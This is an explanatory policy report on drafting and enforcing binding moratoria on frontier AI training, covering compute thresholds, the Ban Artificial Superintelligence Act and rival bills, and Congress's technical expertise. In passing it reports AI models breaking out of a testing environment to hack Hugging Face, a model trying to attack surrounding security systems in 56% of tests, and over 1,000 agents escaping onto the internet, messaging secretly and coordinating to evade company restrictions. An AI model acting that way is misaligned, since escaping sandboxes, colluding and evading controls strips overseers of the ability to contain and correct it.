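# Binding moratoria on frontier AI training: how to draft them and whether they can be enforced

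## What a training moratorium is and what it would stop

A training moratorium is a law that temporarily forbids training AI models above a stated scale or capability. The ban is binding, and a public body is responsible for detecting and punishing violations. The United States has no such law. The closest proposal before Congress is a clause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. The clause would pause work on the most powerful AI systems until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules in place.

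### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It is essentially a list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Training, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on examples and adjusting the weights slightly to improve its output.

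The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the model learns to predict this data, which takes large amounts of computation. Post-training consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples, some labeled by hand, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. The last stage, inference, is running the finished model to answer requests.

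The stages overlap in practice, which complicates lawmaking. During reinforcement learning, a model has to run inference to produce many attempts, so the same chips handle both training and inference. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the same review, reports that gains in ability come increasingly from post-training.

Developers train frontier models in data centers, where thousands of specialized processors called AI chips work together on one training run. The chips, electricity and buildings are expensive and hard to hide, so most plans for enforcing a moratorium start with them.

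### Why operations became the measure of size

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, would need more than 6,000 years to perform that many operations at a realistic rate of about 5 × 10^14 a second, while 25,000 H100s would need about three months. The 25,000 chips alone would cost nearly $800 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for sixteen.

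Developers spend that much because more computation produces better models. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) puts the relation in its simplest form as loss falling roughly as 1/x^k, where loss is the model's error on its training task, x is the number of operations, and k is a positive constant. If k is 0.05, ten times the operations cut the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. The returns shrink, but a developer can forecast them before spending the money.

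*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives practical reasons for regulators to use computation as a proxy for capability: people can count it, detect it and deny it to others, and only a few companies make the chips. The European Union's AI Act already has a threshold of 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order on AI also had a threshold until it was revoked in January 2025, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts. Crossing either threshold brought extra duties, such as reporting, but neither rule forbade a training run.

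The number of operations used in training is only a stand-in for a model's ability, which is what lawmakers worry about. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine.

### What would stop and what would carry on

Under a moratorium, a company could not start a training run above the threshold or, depending on the moratorium's wording, continue one already under way. The models it had already built would stay in service. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Businesses could keep finding uses for existing models, and researchers could keep studying them.

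How much else a moratorium would stop depends on where it sets the ceiling. A ceiling near the size of today's largest runs would affect a handful of companies. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt that could last decades, set theirs far lower. They would ban training above 10^24 operations and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so their agreement would ban another run of that size. A moratorium on training alone would still allow research into better algorithms, which let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some of that research too.

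### Four measures that people confuse with it

The clearest example of a voluntary pause is OpenAI's in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Separately, OpenAI had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and the policy committed it to pausing at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

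OpenAI says the delay was costly, and there is little reason to doubt it. But OpenAI decided which runs to halt, what counted as safe enough and when to resume, and no outsider could have fined it for resuming a week early. Companies can also withdraw such promises. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Competition explains much of this, because a company that stops for a month lets its rivals gain a month on it, and perhaps more once AI does most of the research. A moratorium on pre-training alone would also have missed the runs that worried OpenAI enough to halt them, since those were reinforcement learning runs.

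A ban on releasing models takes effect later than a training moratorium. A company may train any model it likes but needs permission to offer it to the public. The trained model could still be stolen, or act on its own inside the company's network. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, which a release ban does not cover. Sanders and Casar want both a pause on development and federal approval before release.

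A ban on new data centers is blunter than a training moratorium and draws on a different grievance. Many voters opposed new construction before the 2026 elections and also worried about jobs and schooling, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). A construction ban would slow the growth of computing for every purpose, including ordinary inference, while companies kept training in their existing data centers.

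"AI moratorium" can also mean a pause on state AI laws, which restrains regulators rather than developers. Newsmax's *Trump Warns DEI Mandates Are Creating 'Woke AI'* (2025) reported that President Trump called in November 2025 for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced have displaced state laws on AI development for three years (a legal effect called preemption).

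### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, whose page counts almost 32,000 signatories, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

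Fortune (2023) immediately pointed out that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. They also had not explained what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation. No government acted, and the laboratories kept training.

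In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a one-sentence statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures that month, including those of Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and the total later passed 134,000.

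The 2025 statement gives a drafter fewer specifics than the 2023 letter, which set a duration and at least a rough measure of what it covered. The statement has no end date, and it calls for prohibiting an outcome that nobody had yet produced, so an inspector would have nothing to measure until very late. It also doesn't say who would judge whether its two conditions hold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", The Daily Beast reported. He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

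A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 brought the subject to Congress. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. OpenAI later built a test based on the episode to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Over the same months, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for government help in pacing automated AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

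On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023, when he thought models were too weak to do much damage. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk.

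Amodei wanted companies to take enough time over safeguards, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. This does not amount to the industry asking for a moratorium. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote, in a passage quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Trump rejected even that, and within two days he had called the warnings a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the executives to slow down if they were frightened and to stop pretending that they needed permission. Sacks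 is right that a company can slow down alone without permission, but The Business Times found it unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow a joint slowdown, and no company can make its rivals stop.

### The position in December 2026

Several bills on frontier AI are before Congress. Any that don't pass before the next Congress meets on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them to a very different membership. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the November elections, with a few House races still undecided, according to the late-November count in The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

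The president is the same, and he can veto what they pass. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the delaying tactic open to a minority, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every Democrat voted for a moratorium and every member took part, the sums would come out like this:

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
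| Veto override, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Veto override, House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Some kind of AI bill could probably win the four Republican senators needed to break a filibuster, since several have already pushed for action. It would be much harder to win the eleven Republican senators and 31 House members needed to override a veto of a law that their own president calls a gift to China. Before the vote, Trump suggested he might compromise. According to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), he said "I'll become Mr. Veto" but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

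Rob Wiblin, another 80,000 Hours host and an open advocate of a slowdown, sees some ways around the veto. Congress can attach provisions to spending and defense bills that a president would find hard to refuse, hold up nominees, question company staff under oath, and pass narrower measures that both parties like. He doubts that any of this would slow the race enough. He guesses that a law strong enough to do so will need another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face hack, and he thinks people should draft it now, while there is time to think. He has some support in opinion polls, citing 67% of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% who think it is advancing too slowly. But wanting slower progress in general does not mean supporting a particular statute.

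Drafters of a moratorium must answer three questions. The first is whether a statute can define the forbidden act clearly enough that an engineer and a judge would agree on whether a given training run broke the law. The second is whether anyone can detect the act. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the threshold rules that governments have written so far rely on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. The third is whether the state can punish the act. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison, but a long sentence deters only people who expect to get caught.

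The choice of what a moratorium limits can make violations harder to detect. A limit on the number of computing operations used in training is a crude measure of danger, but a run that exceeds it leaves evidence in chip use, electricity use and spending. A limit on capability is closer to what people fear, but an inspector outside the data center may be unable to tell that a model has exceeded it.

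## What the bills before Congress say

Six proposals in Congress would restrain frontier AI, but only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop training runs as soon as it became law. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither bill has become law.

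The Act combines a temporary moratorium on training with a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. The moratorium would apply to systems of a size that companies already build. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban and license advanced AI once the moratorium ended.

### What the pause would forbid

The pause covers "advanced AI systems", which the House bill generally defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard. Including integer operations closes a loophole, because chips can do some training arithmetic with integers, which a limit on floating-point operations alone would not count. The definition has no test of danger, so the pause covers even mediocre models above the threshold and leaves out dangerous ones below it.

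The threshold of 10^25 operations is low by current standards, since the largest training runs were probably ten times bigger by 2025. A cluster of 25,000 H100 chips would take three months to perform 10^26 operations, but only about nine days to perform 10^25. A thousand of these chips, costing roughly $31 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, would reach the threshold in under eight months. The pause would therefore apply to any company that could pay for a cluster of that size, not just to the leading laboratories.

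The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as total authority to define what counts as "advanced". But the threshold would presumably stay at 10^25 until the Senate had confirmed the president's nominee for secretary.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. The words "modify" and "fine-tune" would extend the ban to reinforcement learning runs like those OpenAI halted in August 2026.

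The same words would also cover repairs. If a user found a way to make a popular model explain how to produce a nerve agent, the developer could put a filter in front of the model, but on a literal reading it could not retrain the model to refuse. A hospital that downloaded a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy) and adapted it to medical notes would also be modifying a covered system. A drafter could keep the broad verbs and add a narrow exception for changes that only reduce a model's dangerous abilities, but someone would have to check that each change met that condition.

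Under the Act, a company could not deploy a covered system that it had not released when the pause began, but released models could stay in service, as Casar promised ChatGPT's users. This rule would remove the reward for finishing a run just before the law takes effect, but it would also give a company that expects the bill to pass soon a reason to release whatever it has, tested or not.

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exceptions to the pause for safety research, medicine, defense or anything else. Their press release at introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists none either. Lobbying for all three seems certain if the bill moves. The case for safety research is the hardest to dismiss, because people who study how large models go wrong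 often have to train or modify one.

### How the pause would end and who would police it

The pause would start at once and has no end date. Stan (2026), drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The one-page summary is looser and says the pause lasts until the regulator is "up and running" and has established "clear rules and model review processes". The difference matters because an agency with a tenth of its posts vacant may be up and running but is not fully staffed.

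Congress, the president or the department could delay the end of the pause without breaking the law, because the pause can't end until Congress funds the department, the president nominates a secretary, and the department writes its rules. A president who neglected the department would prolong the pause, so one who opposed the pause would more likely rush the hiring and issue minimal rules to end it sooner.

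Any enforcement of the pause would have to come from the new department while it is still being set up. The sponsors give that department the job of monitoring frontier systems, and in their summaries they name nobody to do it before the department exists. The pause ends once the department is complete and has its rules.

The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and could presumably bring a case in the meantime. But it has no inspectors for AI data centers, so it would depend on employees who came forward and on the companies' own records. The simplest fix is to name an existing agency as interim enforcer and give it access to data centers from the first day.

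The penalties apply to anyone who violates the pause or the ban, or tries to. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they broke the law recklessly, which in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Other individuals could face a ten-year ban from working in the industry. The sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty," under which a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets connected with the violation.

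After the pause, a company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, as Stan explains. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The secretary would get complete access to the company's digital and physical infrastructure, including its data centers, and the department could order a dangerous system taken offline, modified or disabled, all powers that an inspector would want during the pause too.

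### The permanent ban on superintelligence

The ban is defined by a system's capabilities and sets no compute threshold. As introduced, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, and the department would supervise the destruction of any that existed.

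The sponsors had already narrowed this definition before they introduced the bill. Their one-page summary of September 3 covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have permanently banned a system that was only as good as people at many tasks. The release twenty days later covered only systems that were better than people across most domains. It is doubtful that an engineer could apply either test, and how much of the ban a court could apply depends on whether engineers can.

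Between the pause and the ban, the bill restricts what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's list of these includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced AI without human input.

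Accounts differ on how strict this part is. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban could cover models already in use, because current models can deceive people. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise to leave ChatGPT alone.

### Five narrower designs

The other proposals restrain something short of training in general, or wait for an official to act.

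Sanders also sponsors the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), dated March 25, 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. It would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Inspectors could enforce much of it by looking at building sites, which is an advantage over a limit on operations. But, like any construction ban, it would leave companies free to train on the chips they already had. Unlike the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, it would require Congress itself to legislate before construction could resume.

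S. 2938, a September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would restrict the deployment of advanced AI systems but not their training. The Department of Energy would have to set up a testing program within 90 days, and companies could not deploy advanced systems that had not gone through it. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an entry in a research database of AI laws, describes standardized and classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an incident. Such incidents include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming, which roughly means an AI pursuing hidden aims against its overseers' wishes. Companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

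The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times that of the Sanders-Casar pause. Congress Docket notes that the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it. This makes the threshold slower to update, but also harder for a hostile or overeager secretary to change. The bill also gives the work to a department that already has staff, laboratories and experience with classified testing, so it avoids the gap at the start of the Sanders-Casar pause.

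Three more proposals would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development in an emergency. This amounts to a standby training moratorium, which would be effective only if the secretary were willing to use it. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It reported that the revised FRONTIER Act, led by Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models, and would not override stronger state laws.

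Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would act too late to prevent accidents during training and testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

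A speed limit of that kind is the measure in these bills closest to what Amodei asked for in September. It avoids the all-or-nothing choice of a pause, but it requires an agreed way to measure capability at regular intervals, which is harder than counting operations. Transformer also reported that most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would lift the restriction | Position in early December 2026 |
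|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538): the pause | Training, modifying or fine-tuning systems of at least 10^25 operations, and releasing unreleased ones | A fully staffed department with rules in place | Introduced in September 2026, in committee |
| Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Building or upgrading AI data centers | An AI safety law | Introduced in March 2026, not enacted |
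| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Deploying systems of more than 10^26 operations without federal testing | Going through the testing program | Introduced in September 2025, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Dangerous models; in the July text, development during an emergency | A decision by the Commerce Department | Revised since July, not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing advanced models without approval | Federal approval | Not enacted |
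| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models and, if the government chooses, the pace of capability growth | A decision by the regulator | Discussion draft |

### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue that companies are losing control of their AI systems and cannot credibly restrain themselves. Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, gives as its main example an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. According to the release, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The release adds that people have used AI to create new viruses.

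The sponsors also cite the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors say in their release that none of these companies took meaningful steps to honor these promises. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had halted some of its training in August, before the release came out. But the wider argument for a rule that companies cannot waive still holds, since Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise.

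Some people in the industry agree. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who backs the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

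These are serious reasons to want more control over frontier AI, but they don't by themselves show that the control should be a pause at 10^25 operations. The example of the OpenAI agents, for instance, is at least as direct an argument for rules on how companies test and monitor models as it is for a limit on training. The sponsors want to stop first because those rules don't exist yet. Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the gas is not enough. How persuasive that is depends on how close one thinks the danger is.

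### The critics' case

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", arguing that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). He accepts that advanced AI raises real questions for policymakers.

Existing models would stay available during the pause, so the loss would be the improvements that developers did not make in that time. If the pause were limited to six months, someone could at least try to estimate that loss. The Sanders-Casar pause has no end date, and a delay in hiring could deprive medical research of another year of improvements. Castro's objection therefore has more force against this draft than against a pause of fixed length.

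The Trump administration rejects this approach. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes measures against national security risks. The administration also opposes creating new regulators just for AI. Forkast reported that the G20 countries endorsed principles in early September that favor existing, sector-specific rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who co-hosted the meeting, argued that policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem".

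Instead of a statute, the White House has a one-page accord that six AI companies signed on September 29. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called this "self-policing". An interagency group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. The accord is quick and flexible, but it is voluntary, so the sponsors' complaint about earlier voluntary promises applies to it too.

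Even people sympathetic to a pause worry about China. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would also pause. In February, Amodei put a similar condition on slowing down. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites both remarks as support for stopping construction, but the main difficulty is meeting those conditions.

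Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and his bill would direct the AI and State Departments to seek international agreements. But Reagan's treaty bound both sides, while the bill would stop American training first and seek an agreement afterwards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

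### What survives the end of this Congress

The pending bills lapse on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text after that, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee, so the 14 months that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been pending don't carry over. Sponsors can also change the text, which makes reintroduction a convenient time to add an interim enforcer to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and decide on exceptions.

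Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the Democratic agenda from the first day, but Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats have yet to show whether they will support the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. That figure includes voters worried about electricity bills and jobs as well as runaway AI.

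The new majority must also decide which committees will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. On December 1, Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer has not stated his position.

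## What legislators need to know and who can tell them

A staff member on whichever committees handle AI in the new Congress will have to turn "pause advanced AI" into a definition, a threshold and a list of forbidden acts. They need to get about five facts right and have someone with no stake in the outcome check the draft, but they don't need to know how to train a model. The facts probably take a few weeks to learn, but Congress is short of independent reviewers.

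In 2016 legislators from both parties made the mistake of writing a bill that would effectively have banned the end-to-end encryption that protects data on people's phones from hackers. Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella recount the episode in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice.

### Five facts the text depends on

A training threshold counts the total operations used to train a model, but engineers also use "FLOPS" for a chip's speed in operations per second. Even specialists confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, defines the unit for training thresholds as operations "per second". If a statute made the same mistake, a developer would need to run about 20 billion H100 chips at once to reach a threshold of 10^25, so the moratorium would cover nobody.

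The list of forbidden acts depends on which training stages add capability. A drafter who thinks a model is finished after pre-training might ban only the training of new models, which would miss reinforcement learning runs like those OpenAI halted in August.

How fast training methods improve matters most for the clause on revising the threshold. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a run of 10^25 operations would match what once took 9 × 10^25, so a fixed ceiling would in effect have risen ninefold. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, warn that a fixed threshold can also become too strict, by continuing to cover large models that have turned out to be harmless.

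To decide whom the law binds, a drafter also has to know where the chips are and who owns them. Developers rent many of their chips, so a duty that falls only on developers may not let an inspector into the data centers that house them. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on companies that supply computing as well as on developers. CSIS notes that the state's later law, S.B. 53, binds only developers. The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's data center bill would have the Energy Department report every quarter on each AI data center, with inspection and subpoena powers to check the figures.

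To write the inspection clause, legislators need to know what an outsider can observe. Training and inference can use the same chips, so inspectors may not be able to tell them apart by visiting the site or reading its electricity meter. A drafter who assumes they can may leave out the right to read the operator's records, and inspectors will then have no evidence they can use in court.

### Members, staff and support agencies

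A few members of Congress could check much of this themselves. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI and chairs the House Task Force on AI, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu studied computer science, and Representative Bill Foster was a particle physicist.

In September 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Axios that they rarely or never used AI, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. Senate staff have three basic chat tools but no authorized access to agents, which carry out tasks on their own, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI* (2026), so aides may have to write rules about agents they can't use at work. But The New Republic points out that nobody expects members to have farmed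 before they vote on agriculture. An afternoon with a coding agent also wouldn't teach anyone how to count training operations. Members need people who can sort good advice from bad.

Committee staff do most of that sorting. In a 2019 study by Harvard's Belfer Center, people who worked in and around Congress said that committee aides evaluate technical information, while the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' research questions, quickly compiles what others know. Kornberg and Kinsella report that committees lost more than 1,000 positions in three decades, that CRS lost over 27% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and that only 2% of congressional staff have PhDs. In June 2026, CRS was behind even on summarizing bills, and its director asked for money to hire five data scientists and AI developers, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*.

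The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has a science and technology team. The team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, of whom 41 had PhDs, and it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). A drafter who wants a definition checked by someone who works only for Congress would probably do best to start with GAO.

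The obvious source of evidence on what the newest models can do is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing center in the Commerce Department. It has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But it is small, and the fiscal 2026 spending package allowed it only up to $10 million (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), enough to buy about 320 H100 chips. CAISI also answers to the president, so a committee drafting a moratorium that the White House opposes can't count on its help.

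### Outside groups and lobbyists

Outside groups will supply legislators with finished text. Scher and colleagues attach a draft to their proposal for an international agreement, but a drafter who borrows from it needs to notice which provisions are meant for a halt that could last decades. Fellowship programs place technologists in congressional offices, though critics say too many of these programs have industry ties.

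The AI companies know more about frontier training than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose from a moratorium. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million combined, though not all of this was on AI. A moratorium depends unusually heavily on facts that only the companies have, such as how they divide computation between training stages, and they would be giving those facts to people who want to stop their work.

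Relying on a company for technical information can go badly even if the company doesn't lie. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of cameras and sensors along the border. Boeing, which built it, assured lawmakers in 2007 that it would use "proven technology", but the system did not work properly. Kornberg and Kinsella found signs of technical trouble from as early as 2007 that apparently never came up in congressional oversight.

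Surveys of congressional staff are less conclusive than the staffing figures. In 2016, 81% of senior staffers called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, and 24% were very satisfied with what they had. On a similar question, the share who were very satisfied rose from 12% in 2022 to 32% in 2023, The Fulcrum reported. GAO's growth may explain part of that increase. But *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that only 138 people, 5% of those invited, answered the 2023 survey, so some of the increase may come from who chose to reply. Staff can also be satisfied with the expertise available to them and still misunderstand what a clause does.

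### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own agency to advise it on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972, partly because members felt "outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", as one of them put it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how it worked. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. Committee chairs and the board could request studies. For most of its existence, the office had at most 143 employees, plus many contractors. It produced about 750 reports and other papers, and it set out options without recommending one.

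In 1980, for example, Congress considered requiring manufacturers to add chemical markers to explosives so that police could trace them after a bombing. The manufacturers said the markers would be costly and useless. OTA found that the markers could help the police but raised problems of safety and cost. Congress dropped the mandate, as the manufacturers wanted, but with OTA's assessment it did not have to rely on their claims.

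Three years later the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find leakers. OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but not reliably show whether lying had caused it. Congress imposed a moratorium on the expansion while it considered the evidence.

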